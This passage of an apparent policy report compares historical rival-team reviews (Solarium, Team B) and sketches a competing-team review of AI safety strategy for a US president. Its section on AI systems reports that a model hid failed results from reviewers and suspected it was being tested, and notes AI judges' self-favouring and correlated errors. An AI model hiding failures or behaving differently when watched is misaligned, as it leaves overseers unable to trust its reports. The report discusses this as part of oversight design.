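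Separate evidence suggests that the question itself was a problem. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, nearly all the officials in the Pentagon's later interviews had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. Soviet analysts had noticed in satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and poorly protected. Each side took the other's missiles as proof of a plan to attack. If a frightened government builds missiles about as readily as an aggressive one, a build-up is weak evidence of either motive, and even a balanced panel would have struggled to tell which one was behind it.

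The technical exchange went better but may have made the estimate worse. In 1974, US intelligence thought that half the warheads from the Soviet Union's first missiles with independently targeted warheads would land within about 470 metres of their targets. After the accuracy panel challenged this figure, later estimates were generally about 400 metres. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found Soviet documents that put the distance at 650 to 700 metres. If the panel's arguments caused the change, they added about 70 metres to an error of roughly 200.

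It is hard to confirm that this condition holds. Garthoff credited new evidence, rather than Team B's arguments, for the later changes that seemed to follow the team's criticisms, but he was writing about the objectives panel and set the technical reports aside. The Soviet Union began testing more accurate missiles in October 1977, but those tests can't explain a change in the estimate for older missiles.

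A 1985 correction to the SS-19 estimate raised the figure for an improved version of the missile from about 220 metres to about 390, which is within the range in Podvig's documents. By then the United States had started a military build-up that the earlier figures had helped to justify. No such correction was possible on whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Garthoff believed that the answer was clear in retrospect but that intelligence could never have resolved the debate.

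### Other explanations for success and failure

**Eisenhower may not have needed Solarium to make a good decision.** If Immerman is right that he "stacked the deck", Solarium was somewhat politicised, though only mildly, since Task Force C still made proposals he disliked and he kept the results from the public. But the objection removes much of Solarium's value as evidence about how to choose a strategy, because Eisenhower's own qualities may explain both the good procedure and the good decision. None of the other four cases had an undecided leader with the power to act, so they can't show whether the procedure itself helped.

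This objection does not undermine the benefit to other officials. According to Hudson, Susan Eisenhower, a strategist and the President's granddaughter, wrote that he "co-opted" officials through the detailed study of the options. Winning officials over this way helps a government carry out its policy, but a leader could also use it to build support for a bad policy.

**Team B gets the blame for a shift that had other causes.** In the 1974 estimate, the US military services already argued that Soviet leaders expected the nuclear balance to move decisively in their favour. In the 1976 estimate, they went further and described the Soviet build-up as part of an effort to dominate the world. The State Department's analysts dissented in the opposite direction. The CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending, which had doubled, also came out three months before Pipes's panel first met.

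Podvig thinks the panel influenced later estimates of Soviet intentions, and cites the next year's estimate, which described Moscow as seeking the ability to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Garthoff thinks the panel had little direct effect beyond encouraging like-minded officers in Air Force intelligence. Garthoff's view fits the sequence better, because much of the panel's thesis was already in the services' dissents. The estimates also moved back later, and by March 1980 the main text, which Turner largely wrote himself, described rough parity between the two countries, though the services again dissented.

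How the organisers staffed the objectives panel and how others used it are therefore safer grounds for calling it politicised than the claim that it changed American policy, because a badly designed review can have little effect.

**People remember famous cases for how things turned out.** Hudson shows that Solarium's reputation rose after the Cold War ended well for the United States, and rose again when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made many analysts doubt that Washington could still plan. Neither development is evidence about what happened in 1953. Moynihan wanted to judge the 1976 exercise by how well each side had predicted and explained recent events. In 1978 he found that, by this test, the official estimates had largely failed and the panel's approach looked more promising. By 1990 the same test favoured the panel's critics, although the panel's membership and reasoning hadn't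 changed.

Famous cases also draw attention away from ordinary ones. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* points out that writers on alternative analysis concentrate on the 1976 experiment and overlook other mid-1970s efforts to challenge analysts. A fair test would compare rival-team reviews with single panels and routine staff studies from the same years, including forgotten ones. Nobody appears to have compiled a list of these cases, so there is no reliable figure for how often rival teams improve a decision.

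### Candour and outside checking

Eisenhower's teams could propose covert operations and criticise allies because they expected no outsider to read their papers. Kennan said that 50 to 100 people were involved and that the secret held all summer. Hudson traces the first public account to a March 1956 article in *Fortune*. But secrecy also kept outsiders from objecting when it could still help. An economist might have asked why Task Force B gave no total cost, and a Soviet specialist might have asked for a team on détente.

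The conclusions of the 1976 exercise leaked but the evidence stayed secret, so the exercise had the disadvantages of both publicity and secrecy. Mitchell argues that a team that leaks its findings early acts as the judge of a dispute instead of one side in it. He quotes Richard Lehman, a senior intelligence official, who accused Team B members of "leaking all over the place". Lehman was close to events, but he belonged to the agency under attack, and the Senate's investigators could not establish who was responsible for the leaks.

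Gary Hart proposed a remedy in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report, though it has received less attention than his criticism. He wanted the intelligence director to review the estimates regularly and release whatever was safe, in place of selective leaks. Outsiders could then have tested at least part of the argument about Soviet aims. If evidence has to stay secret, a government can give a few outsiders clearance to read it, as Bush did, provided they don't all share one view.

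The Energy Department's group shows that publication works quickly as a check. Critics found errors in its report within weeks, but the government had already used it by then. The best compromise is probably for teams to work in private after the sponsor has promised a date for releasing the membership, instructions and rebuttals together. None of the five cases followed that plan, so this recommendation rests on a judgement about incentives rather than on evidence from the cases.

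### The conditions in order of support

Controlled experiments count for most in this ranking, followed by the contrast among the 1976 panels and then by comparisons between whole cases.

| | Condition | What it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teams make claims that others can check | Eloquence deciding the matter | Strong for short factual questions; moderate for strategy |
| 2 | A capable opponent answers before the decision | Errors that nobody points out | Moderate to strong |
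| 3 | No sponsor picks an estimate team for its conclusion | Verdicts that carry no information | Strong in logic; one comparison that also changed the question |
| 4 | Teams have equal evidence and similar resources | The better-equipped side winning | Moderate in theory; little from the cases |
| 5 | A decider commits to hearing every side | Sponsors stopping at the answer they like | Judgement |
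| 6 | Staff record what the synthesis rejects | Contradictions inside a compromise | Judgement |
| 7 | Private work, then release on a fixed date | Both timid advice and selective leaks | Judgement |

Checkable claims come first because debate most clearly helped judges when they could verify quotations from a text they hadn't read. A decider who can't check claims has to rely on the advocates' confidence, rank and fluency, and the objectives panel had plenty of all three.

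The experiments also support hearing an opponent, though two separate written cases may work nearly as well as a live debate. The opponent has to represent a view that the official side neglects. In 1976 the organisers treated the intelligence agencies as the doves. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this inaccurate because the agencies' analysts held a wide range of opinions. Garthoff later thought the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C". Such a team might have asked whether the Soviet Union was weakening.

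The rule against choosing a team for its conclusion applies to reviews of estimates. In a strategy review, the sponsor should assign conclusions openly and make sure the other conclusions have teams too. In either kind of review, someone without a stake in the answer should choose the members. The Senate committee stated the principle for sponsors: "Policymakers must define the questions, not the answers."

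Equal access to evidence ranks lower because every panel in 1976 had it, including the one that went badly. It is therefore not sufficient, though it may still be necessary. Similar resources matter because, in the incentive model, a weak team may stop searching if it expects to lose.

A committed decider would rank much higher if the factors were ordered only by how plausible their mechanisms are. Teams work harder when someone will act on the result, and a leader who has promised to hear every case can't easily stop after the one he prefers. Mitchell draws on rules for fair debate under which an outsider decides and both sides agree beforehand to accept the decision. The Joint Chiefs came close to this in October 1953, when they complied with a policy they had argued against. Such an agreement requires trust, which was missing from the start in 1976. The CIA's *PFIAB Study*, an internal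 memo, urged colleagues not to be defensive, but expressed the fear that accepting the board's plan for a competitive analysis group would mean "prostituting" the intelligence process. But the only clear example of a committed decider is Eisenhower, and his experience could explain the result as well as his commitment does.

The right kind of synthesis depends on the question. A reader of estimates doesn't have to choose between two conflicting answers, so Cherne was right to keep the rival papers separate. But a government has to act on one policy, so somebody must reject parts of every plan. A written list of what the staff left out and why would let the decision-maker see whether the final policy still depends on an assumption from a plan he rejected.

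## How a competing-team review of AI safety strategy could be run

Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests frontier AI, included these figures in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). If the share keeps rising, governments will have to decide what to do about AI systems that do most of the work of building their successors.

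The design below is this report's own illustration, and no government has adopted it. Each of three teams defends one strategy: agreed capability limits, a centralised national project, or private development with mandatory testing. The US president chooses among them, because most leading AI companies are American and few other governments could seriously attempt all three strategies.

### The question and the three teams

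The president signs one question before anyone chooses the teams: if AI comes to do most of the research at any leading American company, what should the United States do over the next two years? The president also promises to attend a hearing on a fixed date. That is a modest demand, since Smith and colleagues estimate that Eisenhower gave Solarium about a day at the start and a day at the end. A director on the president's staff runs the exercise and has no vote. A separate panel of five writes the terms of reference, which require every plan to include:

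- actions for the first 90 days, with a named official responsible for each
- the cost to the government and to companies, and how long the plan would delay both dangerous capabilities and useful products
- the laws Congress would have to pass
- the likely responses of China and of American allies
- the evidence that would make the team abandon its strategy, and a way out of it
- the best evidence against the plan

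Each team also gets questions about its own weak points.

**The limits team** has to say what its limit measures, who checks it and who must sign. Its hardest problem is open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A limit that binds only closed models might lose much of its effect in about half a year. The team must therefore either extend the limit to the developers of open models, many of whom are Chinese, or argue that a half-year delay is worthwhile.

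**The national project team** has to explain how the government would absorb existing companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported in June that President Trump was open to partial government ownership. But the government could own shares in an AI company without controlling its research, so the team must say whether it wants only shares or control as well. Experts at a 2025 roundtable doubted that a centralised project would work, because the Manhattan Project was secret and government-run, whereas AI research is global and mostly private (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, 2026). The team should also answer the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which points out that every major technological revolution brings calls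 for political control. That is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but earlier technologies couldn't do the research to improve themselves.

**The testing team** starts from a voluntary system. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Making the tests compulsory would probably take an act of Congress. The team also has to cover internal use, because a company could use a model to automate its research for months without releasing it, and testing before release would then come too late for the president's question.

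Supporters of an international halt would object that no team argues for their option. The limits team must therefore estimate the cost of a version that sets its first limit at current capability, which would stop the frontier from advancing. If its members won't defend that version seriously, the panel should add a fourth team to argue for it.

Each team has seven members, as the Solarium teams did in 1953. Three people from outside the White House and the AI companies choose the members. The leader should have defended the team's strategy in public before the review began. The other seats go to specialists in costs, law, China, computer security and machine learning, and to one person who doubts the strategy, whose role everyone knows. The three should appoint the costs specialist first, because Smith and colleagues note that attempts to bring outside economists into Solarium failed.

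### Evidence, timetable and hearing

All the teams read the same files: test results for released and unreleased models, incident reports, company data on how much research AI does, and intelligence on Chinese projects. They also get the government's testing framework, since they can't propose improvements to it without reading it. The White House finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

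| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Panel writes the terms of reference; staff collect evidence |
| 3 | Joint briefings; members privately record their first forecasts |
| 4–7 | Teams write their plans, meeting once to agree on definitions |
| 8 | Staff close the evidence files; teams exchange drafts |
| 9 | Written rebuttals; assessors check disputed facts |
| 10 | Two-day hearing |
| 11–12 | Synthesis, objections and decision |

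On the first day of the hearing, each team presents for an hour and then answers questions from each rival for 45 minutes. On the second day, the president questions all three teams together. The director then announces two events the teams haven't prepared for, such as the theft of a leading model and a test showing that a model had hidden its abilities. Each team has an hour to say what it would change.

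The teams also give probabilities for the same dozen events. Suppose one question is whether China would accept inspectors within a year of an American offer to limit AI. If the limits team says 40 per cent and the project team says 5 per cent, the president can see where they disagree. But nobody will learn the answer if the president makes no offer. At least half the questions should therefore be about events that don't depend on the president's choice, such as whether an open-weight model will pass a particular test by June.

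Staff can score those forecasts by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, so lower scores are better. A team that gave 70 per cent to something that happened scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and one that gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64. Independent forecasters answer the same questions, so the president can compare the teams' scores with those of people who have no plan to defend.

Three technical assessors mark each important factual claim as supported, unsupported or unresolved, but they do not pick a winning team. The president decides after the advisers have each written down a recommendation and then discussed them. They write first because the experiments on debate support collecting separate opinions before discussion.

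### Combining the plans

The three strategies overlap, so the president may want to combine parts of several. Mandatory testing can be combined with either of the others and would produce information that both need. Starting a national project might rule out agreed limits for years, because other countries could see it as a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists an arms race and broken international norms among the drawbacks of a national project. Switching from limits to a project is easier, because a government can still start one if talks on limits fail, though it will have lost time.

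The order of the steps matters as much as the choice of strategy, because one step can make a later one harder. For example, a compromise plan might be to test now, negotiate limits and quietly prepare a national project in case the talks fail. If China discovered the preparations, it might conclude that the talks were a trick. The staff who write the synthesis should therefore list what each step would make harder later, and they should not belong to any of the teams. The teams then have two days to object in writing, and the president receives their objections unedited.

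Sixty days after the decision, the government publishes the terms of reference, the members' names and financial interests, the forecasts, the rebuttals and a list of what was rejected in the synthesis. It announces this schedule at the start of the review, so that a president who dislikes the result can't easily suppress it.

### Evidence, expertise and secrecy

AI companies hold much of the evidence and would bear the consequences of the decision. Britain's experience shows how easily voluntary access can be interrupted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute can't compel companies to share their models. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. A 17-day delay would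 use up a fifth of a 12-week review.

The best way to get evidence from companies is a legal power to demand it before the review starts, but passing the law could take longer than the review. A quicker option is to make cooperation a condition of government contracts. That wouldn't affect companies that don't need the government's business, and others might give up their contracts rather than reveal their methods. Government inspectors could also examine records on a company's premises and give the teams only the answers they need. This would protect trade secrets, but the teams would have to trust the inspectors.

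Experts without a stake are also scarce. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to Britain's prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to keep chairing a public research agency. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister calling this "a clear conflict of interest" and asking whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by stepping out of particular decisions (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

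Nonprofits have commitments too. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, had called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The organizers could therefore hear company staff and campaigners as witnesses and fill most seats with people from nuclear safety, aviation or cryptography. These outsiders would need a few weeks of teaching and would probably miss some mistakes that a machine-learning researcher would catch.

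The facts may also change while the teams are writing. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February it was doubling in under five. At a doubling time of five months, the tasks would grow by nearly half during a 12-week review. The timetable therefore closes the evidence in week 8 and allows one short update before the hearing. The final policy should also name events that would bring the teams back, such as AI leading three-quarters of a company's research. This would make the policy less stable, and companies and allies may hesitate to act on a policy that could be reopened within months.

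Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish, including working methods of attack and weaknesses in data centres. This material can go in a secret annex for a few cleared outsiders to check. The public version would still give the assessors' finding on each claim. Readers without clearance would have to take some findings on trust, and officials would be tempted to classify embarrassing material as dangerous. An independent reviewer should therefore approve each deletion from the public version.

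### A company board, a government or a group of states

A board, a government and an international body could each run a competing-team review, but on different questions, because none of them can decide for every company and country.

| | Company board | National government | Group of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can carry out | Limits on its own models | A testing law, a national project, an offer to negotiate | Shared limits and inspections |
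| Access to evidence | Best, but only its own | Depends on law or goodwill | Depends on what members share |
| Likely speed | Weeks | Months | A year or more |
| Main weakness | Commercial stake; rivals may not follow | Can't bind other countries | One large member can block it |

An AI company's board could ask rival teams when the company should let a new model work on its successor. The board would have better evidence than any government, but investors and staff limit what it can do. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days, after most employees threatened to leave. A board that wants a real review should first get its main investors to support the process, though they may then try to influence the question the teams are given.

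A national government is the best fit for the full design. In the United States, Congress could also be the decider. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a special committee of both chambers on automated AI research. Such a committee could draft a testing law but couldn't negotiate limits with other countries.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The G20 is a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would rest on four guardrails: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public good. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee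 on AI. The announcement does not mention competing teams.

All three teams in the illustration could accept those guardrails and still disagree, so the compact alone would not settle which strategy to choose. The G20 also works by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the difficulties. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. If the talks take all of 2027, Britain may have no power that year to demand evidence from companies.

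Britain could still use the method for a narrower question, such as how countries could check that developers keep control of their systems. Burnham's committee would make the decision. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, which is too soon for a review to influence them. A review that started in January 2027 would finish before the end of March and could shape Britain's negotiating position.

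Several governments could also run separate reviews with the same terms of reference and then compare the results. They would not need a common decider, but they would probably hold back their most sensitive intelligence, and their teams might disagree because they had read different files.

### What the review is worth

Staff time for three teams of seven working for eight weeks would cost about £670,000, at £4,000 per person per week. That is small compared with the £500 million that Britain's latest Budget allocated to AI testing, cyber defence and related protection. The delay is a bigger drawback than the expense.

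Suppose AI that automates its own research is either hard to control or manageable. The president thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is hard to control. The scores below are invented and run from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the best outcome.

| Strategy | If control is hard | If control is manageable | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | 70 | 60 | 64 |
| National project | 0 | 90 | 54 |
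| Mandatory testing | 30 | 85 | 63 |

The expected score for limits is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64. Without a review, the president narrowly prefers limits to testing.

Now suppose a review reaches the right verdict about control 75 per cent of the time in either world. It reports that control is hard with a probability of 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 45 per cent. After that report, the president's belief that control is hard rises from 40 to 67 per cent, and limits remain the best choice. After the opposite report it falls to 18 per cent, and testing becomes the best choice. The expected score with the review is:

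(0.30 × 70 + 0.15 × 60) + (0.10 × 30 + 0.45 × 85) = 71.25

The review therefore adds 7.25 points. If waiting 12 weeks subtracts 4 points, the net gain is 3.25, so the review is still worth running. It would not be worth the wait if its reliability fell below about 65 per cent.

The calculation changes if the more persuasive team sometimes wins whatever the facts are. Suppose this happens in half of all reviews, so that those verdicts are no better than a coin toss. Overall reliability then falls to 62.5 per cent. The review adds only about 3.4 points, less than the 4 points lost to delay, so the president should decide at once. The review breaks even when persuasiveness decides about 42 per cent of verdicts.

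| Review | Score before delay | Score after delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 64 |
| Always right | 82 | 78 |
| Right 75% of the time | 71.3 | 67.3 |
| Eloquence settles half the verdicts | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Project team always wins on eloquence | 54 | 50 |

In the last row, the president trusts a review that would have recommended the national project in either world, and ends up 14 points worse off than with no review.

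Nobody knows how reliable a real strategy review would be. In the two experiments on disputed or unfamiliar claims, people were right 70 and 58 per cent of the time after a debate. One result is above the 65 per cent threshold and the other is below it, and questions about strategy are harder to judge. This uncertainty is the main reason for giving the assessors a week to check facts before the president hears anyone speak.

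The president can also reduce the harm from delay by requiring companies to report their internal use of AI while the review runs. If this lowers the harm to 2 points, the review has to be right only 58 per cent of the time for its benefit to offset the delay.

A president who is fairly sure gains much less from a review. One who initially sees a 10 per cent chance that control is hard would choose the national project. A review that is right 75 per cent of the time could at most move this president to testing, and it would add only about 1 point. The AI Security Institute's letter suggests that many officials should be less sure than this president. According to Faisal, the institute called itself "highly uncertain" in the letter but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls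 for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

### AI systems on the teams

AI systems could draft plans, check budgets and search thousands of pages of evidence. They might help most by rehearsing a case hundreds of times, since people can argue it before the president only once. Staff could have AI judges hear the same case in a different order, with the sides swapped or in plainer language. If the verdict changes when only the style does, that is a warning that the judges are responding to eloquence.

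Repeating the review helps less if the AI systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each AI reviewer misses a serious flaw 20 per cent of the time. If ten reviewers made independent mistakes, all ten would miss it about once in ten million cases. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, they will all miss the flaw at least 10 per cent of the time, however many reviewers there are.

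AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in the same year that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Using systems from several developers is therefore sensible, but it only partly solves the problem.

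An AI system might also favour the company that built it, which would be a serious problem in a review of how to regulate that company. Staff can test for this by swapping the companies' names in a document and seeing whether the system's advice changes. They could also include an open-weight model running on government computers, so that the companies wouldn't see secret evidence. The open-weight model would be somewhat weaker than the best closed models, and its developer might be Chinese.

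Some current models are also hard to supervise. Faisal reports that when the AI Security Institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85 per cent of runs that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a rehearsal is therefore weak evidence that such a model would behave well in the review.

AI could also make the problem of eloquence worse. Researchers at the AI Security Institute and several universities reported in *Science* in 2025 that some training methods made chatbots up to about 50 per cent more persuasive. These methods also tended to make the chatbots' claims less accurate. The teams should therefore use AI to find and check evidence but write and present their own arguments, and they should disclose which systems they used. The president should not let an AI judge choose between the teams, even if it performs well in rehearsal,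 because the choice is partly about values.

### Expert panels, forecasts and pilots

A single panel of seven experts would need a third of the people and could report on all three strategies. It would suit technical questions on which people mostly share aims, such as how to measure AI's share of a company's research. Large panels can also give governments a common account of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, had about 100 expert contributors and made no policy recommendations. A government that wants three developed plans would have to ask a panel for them specifically, and members who favour one plan may put less work into the others.

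Forecasting is even cheaper and can continue for years. It can also show which forecasters deserve attention, because their predictions eventually turn out right or wrong. Forecasters can estimate how likely China is to accept inspectors, but somebody else has to design the inspections and decide what to offer in return.

A small pilot gives the government evidence that none of these methods can produce. The government could ask two companies to let inspectors test their models before internal use during a three-month trial, then measure the delays and count the problems found. The trial would provide little evidence about rare catastrophes, because almost everybody expects three months to pass without one. Companies that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest. A national project is hard to try on a small scale because its supporters want it for its size and speed.

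These methods work well together. Forecasts should come first because they can show whether a full review is worth the delay. If the president would choose the same strategy across the whole range of credible forecasts, there is little reason to set up rival teams. If the choice would change within that range, the review can start while volunteer companies run the testing pilot, and the teams can use the pilot's early results at the hearing.
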